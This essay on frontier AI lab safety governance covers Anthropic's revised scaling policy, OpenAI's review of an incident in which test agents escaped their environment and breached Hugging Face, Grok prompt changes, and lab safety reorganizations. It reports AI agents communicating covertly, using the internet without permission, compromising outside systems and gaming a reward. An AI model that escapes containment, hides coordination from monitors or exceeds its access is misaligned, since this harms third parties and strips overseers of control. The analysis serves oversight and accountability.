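In September 2023 Anthropic made a stronger promise than most of its rivals did. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, describes the commitment as covering both development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

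Anthropic replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Strong arguments for safety at the higher capability levels are now mostly in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

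Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, one that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has helped double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safety measures, it must delay until its own are at least as good.

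Suppose Anthropic builds such a model while one careful rival is six months behind and one careless rival is three months behind. Anthropic is not far enough ahead for the first commitment to apply, and the careless rival rules out the second. Neither commitment would apply if Anthropic could not tell how careful its rivals were. From October 2024, Anthropic had needed to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, so missing evidence was a reason to wait. Missing evidence can now leave the company free to continue, and this change may matter more than the loss of the word "pause."

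Under Anthropic's new policy, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models already create similar risks. This gives people outside management a larger role than they have in an ordinary decision. In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best, as every company already is, and in the current policy it promises to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

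According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth much. It is fairer to say that Anthropic withdrew a promise before its hardest test. By its own account, the company had not yet faced a situation that required it to pause while less careful rivals continued. Still, people who joined or trusted Anthropic because of the earlier promise had reason to feel misled.

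Anthropic has also kept adjusting the thresholds. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of stricter protections, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It first activated ASL-3 protections that same month. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that this threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize." Anthropic gave a plausible technical reason for each change. But a threshold that changes as models approach it is less useful for settling an argument in launch week, and a promise to publish every change only partly makes up for that.

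### When a rival goes first

OpenAI's clause lets it adjust its safeguards after a less careful rival's release only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework likewise said that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

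The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard at one lab does little good if anyone can get the same dangerous help from another. A careful lab that stops may also lose its influence over research and regulation. Anthropic fears that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Some protections are also beyond the ability of any single company. The research institute RAND judged that it was "currently not possible" to secure a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A lab that made such security a condition of further training might have to stop indefinitely while others carried on.

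Anthropic could have kept its old promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected that option because it would have defeated the policy's purpose. This is a good reason to prefer an honest, weaker commitment to a strict one that nobody expects the company to keep. Still, Anthropic credits the old rules with pushing it to develop better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, because staff knew that a launch depended on those filters. Its new safety goals are public, and it will grade its own progress, but missing a goal does not automatically stop a model's release.

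The clauses could also produce the result they are meant to avoid. If every lab may lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful competitor, that competitor effectively sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions limit this danger, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them. An independent body could better judge whether the rival's model was as dangerous, and its protections as weak, as a company eager to launch believed.

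The case for flexibility is much stronger for long pauses than for short ones, because a lab that stopped for two years could fall far behind. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, delayed Astra for several more, and then released the most capable model it had ever made widely available. Labs could reasonably promise delays of a few weeks whatever their rivals do, and reserve exceptions for longer ones. In October 2026, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had since paused training on its most advanced models until it had more safeguards in place, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

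For longer delays, both companies now want rules that also bind their competitors. Anthropic's policy favors having third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI proposed at the end of November that labs agree on successive limits to AI capability and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) recounts the company's argument that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. The proposal left open where the first limit would be and what a lab would have to do to pass it.

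## Incident review and warnings that stay inside one team

A promise to pause is useful only if the people who can order the pause hear about the danger. In OpenAI's best-documented failure of incident review, they did not hear in time. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally left their intended environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face. People at OpenAI had seen related activity more than six weeks earlier.

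### Who knew what at OpenAI

According to OpenAI, around May 26 an internal team, which it did not name, saw an agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools) exchanging messages through an unauthorized channel. The team also saw agents using the internet without permission.

On June 27 a security monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability and recognized that the agents were leaving messages for each other. They advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

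Late on July 4, heavy use by the agents took down a shared internal service. While restoring it the next day, responders found that an unauthorized user had administrator-level control, and they opened a security incident. They took the service offline within hours, revoked credentials, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or what it meant. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

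Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. Another alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop the tests. On July 20 its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI system during its own investigation.

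| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | Days since previous step | Days before or after the breach began on July 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team sees unauthorized messages and internet use | – | 46 before |
| June 27 | On-call staff advise that the test can continue | 32 | 14 before |
| July 5 | An outage leads to a security incident | 8 | 6 before |
| July 7 | Tests resume | 2 | 4 before |
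| July 19 | A new alert leads staff to stop the tests | 12 | 8 after |
| July 20 | Staff link the activity to Hugging Face | 1 | 9 after |

Fifty-five days passed between the first sighting and the discovery. Better detection would not have shortened the longest delay, the 32 days after May 26, because people had already seen the activity. It is more surprising that the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board, since the on-call staff knew about it by June 27, eight days earlier. The warning apparently was not passed on among the people who handled incidents, or between them and the researchers.

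The July 5 team quickly dealt with the problem it had found. Rebuilding the service also removed the message board, but OpenAI had kept the old storage. Anyone who knew about the May sighting would have had good reason to read the files there before the tests restarted.

Shutting everything down also took time. By July 23, staff had reported that every job using that family of models had stopped, but on July 29 they found and shut down one more copy.

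### Why nobody connected the warnings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar problem at NASA. In January 1986, a seal in one of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets failed in cold weather, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and that the organization's ordinary ways of working had hidden the danger from them. Many people had assumed that the managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

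Part of her explanation was what she called structural secrecy, meaning that an organization's structure can keep people from learning what their colleagues know, even if nobody is trying to hide it. Specialists work in separate units and use their own terms. They also shorten their reports for busy managers, who may then see a conclusion without the specialists' doubts about it.

This fits OpenAI's account closely. A research team could see a model misbehaving, while the on-call staff saw suspicious network traffic and the July 5 responders saw a broken service. Even after OpenAI connected these events, it at first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue," according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It concluded only later that the models had turned to misaligned strategies because their tasks were hard.

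Warnings can get lost this way even if everyone is fairly conscientious. Suppose a warning has to go through three people before it reaches someone who can act, and each passes it on 80% of the time. It will get through only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Local ownership probably makes this worse, because a team that expects to fix its own system has less reason to tell anyone else what went wrong. French-Owen described how OpenAI had also divided its internal chat into workspaces with different permissions. No public evidence shows that those divisions contributed here, but they are the kind of arrangement Vaughan meant.

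Vaughan's other explanation is normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a danger they can see. At NASA, engineers found damage to the seals after several flights. They studied it, concluded that the risk was acceptable and kept flying. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, so worse damage later seemed acceptable too.

OpenAI staff were used to models cheating on tasks. The company calls this "reward hacking" and describes fighting it as "a constant effort." The test was also supposed to measure how well models could hack, so hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was working. Security teams often receive alarms caused by their colleagues' authorized tests and usually close the case once they find the source. The on-call staff may have reasoned this way on June 27.

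This explanation has less evidence behind it than structural secrecy does. Vaughan could follow years of recorded decisions about the seals, whereas OpenAI has described only one explicit decision to let the activity continue. Unauthorized communication between agents increased during training, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a later review found this. Because staff had not yet measured the trend, they could not have grown used to it.

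Vaughan also warned that danger signs look much clearer after a disaster than at the time, when they may be weak, mixed with good news or so common that people stop noticing them. This is a fair defense of the team that saw the first signs in May, but a weaker one for the restart on July 7, because by then responders knew that someone had taken control of a service the agents used.

### What OpenAI changed

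OpenAI had an "AI Safety Incident Response Plan" before the incident. The company said that new kinds of model behavior did not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so it is adding a central process for misaligned behavior. The process will define which behaviors staff must escalate and how urgently. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. The team in May appears to have seen both, so under this process it would not have had to decide whether they were important enough to report.

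The new process will also name the teams that must take part in a response and settle who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart on July 7. A named approver would have had more reason to ask whether anyone had seen similar activity before, but would also have needed a way to search old alerts, including closed ones. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), which collects the views of security practitioners, recommends comparing agents' activity across separate runs, because some of it looks suspicious only when viewed together.

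For severe alerts, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding the activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. If OpenAI meets both targets, a dangerous run should continue for no more than about an hour after detection. On July 19, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests.

The definition of a false alarm may matter more than the time limit. On June 27 the monitoring tool correctly flagged unusual activity, and staff correctly traced its source but judged that it could continue. Under the new rule, staff could make the same mistake in less than 30 minutes, unless OpenAI clearly defines a model exceeding its task as a real incident, even during a hacking test.

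Notifying the safety, security and research teams together should help. If each team would act on a warning 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, compared with 51% for three people passing on a message in turn. But the teams may not act independently. If each team knows that the other two received the alert, it may leave the response to them.

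OpenAI tested its current monitoring on records of the incident and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitors detect this behavior, and they may do less well with a new kind of failure. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue, so another alert would have prevented the breach only if its recipient had decided differently.

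Much of the plan was unfinished in August. OpenAI described the new process under the heading "Changes made," but wrote about most of it in the future tense. It was also still developing ways to stop a whole category of tests across the company and to end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert.

Research teams will lose some control over their own experiments because of this, and false alarms will interrupt expensive work. If nine out of ten pauses prove unnecessary, managers may want to relax the rule, and staff may start to expect the next alert to be false too. OpenAI could watch for this by recording every decision to pause or not, and checking later which were right.

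### What OpenAI has not explained

OpenAI's technical report said that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. A company blog post the same day said they "should have," and that weaknesses in how OpenAI responded to and escalated the signals contributed to the incident. Neither document explains why the people who saw the signals acted as they did.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report gives essentially none of its employees' reasoning. He took the report to mean that a team had seen the message board several times and decided not to interfere, stop work or tell senior people. That goes a little further than OpenAI's account. Staff did advise against stopping the test on June 27, but the May team may have made no such decision. It may have told a manager who did nothing, or thought it could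 fix the problem itself. OpenAI would need to know which of these happened before it could choose the right remedy, because an escalation rule helps a team that does not know whom to tell but helps much less when a manager ignores the team's warning.

Jake Williams, a security expert quoted by IANS, was harsher about July. He said OpenAI's security team clearly knew that agents were exploiting the shared service and still failed to add enough monitoring to catch a repeat, which he called "nothing short of negligence." OpenAI had removed credentials and blocked the weakness it knew about. Still, Williams has a strong point about monitoring, because OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests.

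The report also omits the instructions that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Those instructions would help outsiders judge whether the researchers had set clear limits on what the agents could do.

OpenAI chose to invite METR and Redwood Research to investigate. But the review involved only three researchers, who studied the behavior of the models rather than the staff, and OpenAI decided which period they could examine. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, give that period as June 26 to July 13, while Forlini gives it as July 7 to July 13. Both periods exclude the first sighting in May and the discovery later in July, and Forlini's also excludes the decision of June 27.

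State officials may eventually learn more about the incident. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about it in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The most useful evidence would be the messages that the May team and the on-call staff sent at the time, because these would show what both groups thought before they knew the outcome.

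### Changes to Grok that bypassed review

At OpenAI, several people saw a danger, but the information did not reach the right colleagues. xAI had almost the opposite problem in 2025, when one employee could change how its chatbot, Grok, behaved in public without anyone else's approval.

In February of that year, users noticed that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. xAI reversed the change. Babuschkin treated the problem as one person's misunderstanding, but a company that hires quickly will always have people who have not absorbed its culture, and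 it needs a review process that works for them too.

Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

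Publishing the prompts gave outsiders a chance to notice a bad change, as they had in February, and a second reviewer would make it harder for one person to act alone. xAI also explained itself within about two days, much faster than most companies do. But it did not publicly identify the person responsible or explain why that person was able to bypass the review.

Then in July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologized and blamed a change to the software around the underlying language model, not the model itself. The change had restored old instructions for 16 hours, and they encouraged Grok to match the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI removed the old code.

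The checks xAI had promised in May covered employees who changed the prompt directly, but in July the harmful instructions came back through a different part of the system. OpenAI made a similar mistake the following July, when it repaired the weakness it had found and restarted its tests before it understood what the agents had been doing. Reviewers who ask only how to stop the last failure from recurring can miss other ways the same result could happen. After May, xAI could also have asked how any change to Grok's instructions might reach the public without a person checking it.

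Vaughan's ideas fit xAI less well than OpenAI. Normalization of deviance involves people who believe they are following the rules, whereas xAI said the employee in May had broken them. That may be true, but it is also a convenient explanation for the company because it blames one person. xAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell whether other employees had also been skipping review.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

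Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by July 24. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a model gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems in each incident. Anthropic notified its testing partner, Irregular, and contacted the affected organizations on July 27. It published its findings on July 30.

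Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left the test environments connected to the internet without either company's knowledge. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything either. As far as anyone has disclosed, nobody saw a warning, so there was none to stay inside one team. Each company seems to have relied on the other to make sure the environment was closed, much like the engineers in Widder and Nafus's study who left questions of harm to a later stage.

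The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar (2026), a member of Congress from Texas, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs, whether anybody had warned the company of the risk, and what its rules were for escalating incidents to its leaders. He said Anthropic had not fully answered these questions when he first asked them in August.

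Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that an earlier security campaign had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all." It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only checked a sample of the records afterward. Incident-reporting laws can't easily close this gap because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

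The first search also missed an incident. Anthropic's AI agents searched about 141,000 test runs but overlooked a set that turned out to have had internet access. Staff discovered the mistake in August while gathering records for METR. There they found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. At one minute per record, a person working full time would have needed about 77 years to review the 9.2 million. Labs use AI to look for incidents because there are so many records to check. The volume is also why on-call staff who see many harmless alerts may come to expect the next one to be harmless too.

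Some evidence of this comes from Anthropic's training rather than its tests. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026 the company was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. The reviewers may have grown too used to false alarms or had too little time. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and reinstated those only after repairs.

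Anthropic has also caught problems early. In February it noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. It threw away three days of training, a small loss compared with a canceled launch, and restarted from an earlier version. Acting on a warning is presumably much easier when the people who see the problem can also fix it. At OpenAI, the team that spotted the problem in May needed people outside the team to act.

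A company that publishes quickly may have to correct itself later. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. It said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. The correction is a good sign for Anthropic's review process, but it also means the July account made the models look safer than they were.

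Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture," in which reviews look for faults in the system and don't punish the people involved. Engineers use this approach because people who fear punishment tend to hide their mistakes. If members of the OpenAI team that saw the first signs in May had worried about raising a false alarm, it would have suited them. A review can protect individuals and still explain what each team knew and why it made its decisions, but neither company has yet published that much detail. Anthropic's agreement with METR may produce a fuller account, since METR will have at least eight weeks and can talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information.

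## Where safety staff sit and why labs keep reorganizing them

On July 10, 2026, the day before the Hugging Face breach began, WIRED reported that OpenAI had merged its safety and research teams. The timing was probably a coincidence, since OpenAI did not connect its models to the breach until July 20. But the merger addressed poor coordination between safety staff and the people training and testing models, a problem the incident soon made obvious. OpenAI had already reorganized its safety work about five times since 2023.

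### Three designs

A company can give its safety staff their own team, spread them among research and product teams, or combine research and safety in one division. The choice affects whom safety researchers have to persuade and who decides their raises. Labs rarely disclose who writes safety researchers' performance reviews, so the table shows what usually follows from each reporting line.

| | Separate safety team | Embedded safety staff | Merged division |
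|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets priorities | The head of safety | The research or product manager | One executive over both |
| Who controls computing power | Company leaders, at the team's request | The research or product team | The same executive, within the division's budget |
| Who writes performance reviews | A safety manager | Often the research or product manager | A safety manager who answers to that executive |
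| How it tends to fail | Isolation | Capture by the launch schedule | Loss of an independent voice |

A separate safety team can spend a year studying a danger that no current product poses, because its own manager chooses the problem and judges the result. But researchers on other teams may change a model without telling the safety team, and the safety team may report its findings after the decision they were supposed to inform.

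Embedded safety staff hear about changes early, but they work for a manager who has promised a launch date. Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests that the manager can easily reward a launch but has difficulty measuring a danger avoided. After a few performance reviews, a safety researcher may propose only the tests that fit the schedule.

The head of a merged division can delay a training run to fix a safety problem without negotiating with another department. That person also settles disputes within the division, so the chief executive and the board may never learn that the safety staff disagreed with a recommendation.

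A made-up example helps explain why companies go back and forth between separate and embedded safety teams. Suppose a separate team notices 50% of the serious problems in new models and presses 80% of those with the people who can act. Embedded staff notice 80% but press only half of them. Either way, staff press 40% of the problems. A manager frustrated that the separate team learns of problems too late will embed its members, and a few years later another manager will notice that they seldom object and separate them again. If the company kept both groups and they worked independently, at least one would press 64% of the problems (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), but the company would have to pay for both.

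### The 2023 split and the 20% pledge

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. The company gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three groups, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed them for dangerous abilities, and Superalignment looked for ways to control future AI systems smarter than any human. There was a good case for separating these jobs, because a team that handles today's misuse will always have more urgent work than preparing for superintelligence.

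Superalignment was also promised ample computing power. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, under co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Later accounts, including The Next Web's, shorten this to 20% of the company's computing power, which is a much bigger promise for a growing company. If OpenAI's total compute had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of the total by the fourth year.

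Even the smaller promise was unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, drew on about six people familiar with the team's work. One said OpenAI had never told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. The first version would have given the team four times as much computing power as the second. Under the third, OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years and still kept its promise.

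In practice, the Superalignment team's chips came out of OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra capacity between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati helped make the decisions. All of Kahn's sources said the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to requests for comment.

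These sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, so the shortage is well supported. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise. The team existed for only ten months of the four years the pledge covered, and the article gives no figure for what it received. OpenAI made the pledge to the research effort, so chips supplied to other teams doing similar work might also count. Either way, the pledge gave Superalignment no decision rights, so the team had to request its share from executives who also had to supply every other project and could keep refusing.

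According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over chips, and he stopped working at OpenAI after voting to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Five sources said the chip shortage got worse after that, though another said it had existed from the start.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike's public criticism by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about controlling later ones. OpenAI would make much of the same argument for integration two years later.

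Safety staff who are moved to other teams may still leave. In August 2024 Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 people remained of some 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. He thought those who left had given up individually. His figures are estimates and cover several teams besides Superalignment.

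### Teams that ended when their leaders left

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. In his farewell message, which the newsletter Obsolete published, Brundage said the team's economists would move under the company's new chief economist and the other staff would join various teams. He was also arranging to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam was then building.

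Mission Alignment lasted 16 months. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and transferred its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had created the team to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone, although some accounts call it Superalignment's successor. Its end was therefore a smaller loss to technical safety research than the name suggests, but any AGI Readiness project that had survived there now had to move to a third team.

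The Preparedness team had a different history because OpenAI's safety framework required someone to keep doing the team's work. Aleksander Mądry set up the team in 2023. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to another research job in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring to become an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson then said that several teams shared the preparedness work, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI put governance under the Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal, and planned to change the group's leader every year.

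About ten months after Candela stepped down, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness. He held the job for around five months before moving to work on AI that can improve itself. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI again divided the team's responsibilities by subject, though it denies having disbanded the team. Agarwal left that month too, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

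These changes fit the founding culture that French-Owen described, in which someone starts building something and a team forms around it. Such a team has trouble outlasting the person who started it. That is acceptable for a prototype, which the company can drop if nobody wants to continue, but a safety commitment may need someone to remember it for years. A former employee told Obsolete that they "could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it.

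Frequent moves also break up the informal contacts that safety staff rely on, a complaint Ali and colleagues heard in interviews with AI ethics workers. The Financial Times reported in August that repeated reshuffles had frustrated OpenAI's staff.

### Has the 2026 merger brought safety closer to decisions?

Under the July plan, OpenAI's safety teams report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, who reports to Chen, the chief research officer. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain took over, at first on an interim basis. As Gizmodo pointed out, Glaese was already head of alignment, so she had led safety work before taking charge of the merged division.

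Chen argued that the merger would involve safety staff earlier. A team that joins while researchers are planning the training can ask for different tasks or better monitoring, which may be much less disruptive than a delay just before launch. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to block a product. aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, an opinion piece, argues that the new structure moves safety further from decisions about how often OpenAI releases models. That seems doubtful, because Chen is close to those decisions. The more serious worry is that he also has research goals to meet.

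The Hugging Face incident gives some support to Chen's diagnosis, since staff had failed to pass on warnings under the old structure. But the failure also involved security staff, and putting safety and research under one executive would not by itself have connected security to either group. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness when it announced the merger. Within about three weeks, OpenAI no longer had one, at least in the earlier form.

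OpenAI's later decisions to slow Astra and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence for the merger, because a safety division with no influence would have struggled to get either. But after a breach that brought congressional letters and subpoenas, OpenAI might have been just as careful under its old structure.

Dividing Preparedness among leaders for each area of risk could make it harder to see how risks combine. A model that can both hack and speed up AI research may be more dangerous than either specialist would conclude alone. The leaders all report to Jain, who is now the first person up the reporting line responsible for how the risks combine, and who also has to deal with launches. The split has advantages too, because each leader can work closely with the engineers in their field, whereas colleagues can send warnings to a central team and then forget them.

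Integration may also change which kinds of safety work get computing power. The 2023 pledge was for research on controlling systems that did not yet exist, so the roughly 20% that OpenAI's new monitoring adds to the cost of running a model does not fulfill it. Monitoring makes the current model safer to use, which gives a research executive an immediate reason to fund it. A project that might help in five years has a weaker claim on the same budget, which is why OpenAI gave Superalignment its own team.

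There is also some evidence that safety staff have become less sure of what they may say. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and unsure of the rules. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he checked in with his managers throughout and understood that senior leaders supported the work. The three give one side of a dispute and do not blame the merger, but if their account is accurate, Balesni's managers' approval did not protect him from being fired.

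Outside assessors could restore some independence, because OpenAI does not write their performance reviews. In November OpenAI began a pilot with staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists procedures for resolving disputes, talking to employees and disclosing conflicts of interest. It also provides for cooling-off periods, which can make an assessor less tempted to please a possible future employer. Many safety researchers said the program gave far less access than OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even with full access, the assessors could not replace an internal safety team, because they have no say over what OpenAI trains next.

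### Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Meta moved its safety staff toward products earlier than OpenAI did. In September 2022 it broke up the Responsible Innovation team that Krieger had led. Fourteen months later, The Information reported that Meta was also splitting up its Responsible AI team. Most of that team's members went to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that these employees would continue to support that work across the company.

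Business Insider had reported earlier in 2023 that the Responsible AI team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could carry out its projects. Meta could therefore reasonably argue that the team's members would achieve more inside the product group, but the risk was that they would now share that group's deadlines. In 2025, Meta also shifted authority toward product teams by giving them the final say over many privacy risks, though that change involved different staff and did not necessarily result from the earlier one.

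Unlike Meta's approach, OpenAI's merger left safety with its own head and teams, so a safety researcher there can still have a manager who works on safety. Someone Meta transferred to the generative AI group may have had only a product manager to complain to.

Google has moved safety staff closer to its models while keeping a distinct safety group. In April 2024 it transferred its responsible-AI researchers from Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building and scaling the models. It moved other responsibility staff to a central trust and safety team. Google DeepMind said that year that one organization under Anca Dragan included both researchers studying the dangers of AGI and staff who trained its Gemini models to behave safely. The two groups can easily share findings, but an urgent problem with Gemini can take people away from long-term research. Review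 councils with members from other parts of the company provided a second opinion.

Anthropic's alignment researchers study how to make models behave as intended, its interpretability researchers study what happens inside them, and its safeguards team works on preventing misuse. As of 2025, the frontier red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, belonged to the policy side of the company. The testers therefore had a manager who was outside model development but still within Anthropic.

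Safety authority at Anthropic is less separate from research than this list of teams suggests. In October 2024 the company made its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, its Responsible Scaling Officer as well. He understood the models and had enough standing to be heard, a standing that OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked after Sutskever stopped working there. But he had to judge the risks of research he helped lead, much as Glaese and Chen do at OpenAI.

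### What a reorganization alone cannot prove

A company may dissolve a safety team because it cares less about safety, because someone resigned, to save money, or because it sincerely believes the team was too isolated. Outsiders often conclude that it cares less about safety. OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing in 2026, and it described the change to Preparedness as streamlining. According to The Next Web, nobody appears to have lost a job in that change. An anonymous source, who may have had a motive for saying so, told Axios that the wider run of executive departures was an overdue clearing out of weak leaders.

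A new safety title does not prove that a company has become more careful. Glaese has a very senior job with "safety" in its title, but that does not show whether she would delay a major model against Chen's wishes, or whether the board would hear about it if he overruled her. The best evidence would be a record of disagreements between safety and research leaders, including who won and whether the losing side could appeal.

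Labs could also help outsiders compare the designs by publishing how much computing power their safety teams requested and received each quarter, and how many team members were still doing safety work a year after a reorganization. For Superalignment, the computing figures would show how much of its 20% pledge OpenAI had fulfilled before it disbanded the team.

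## Internal dissent and what resignations show

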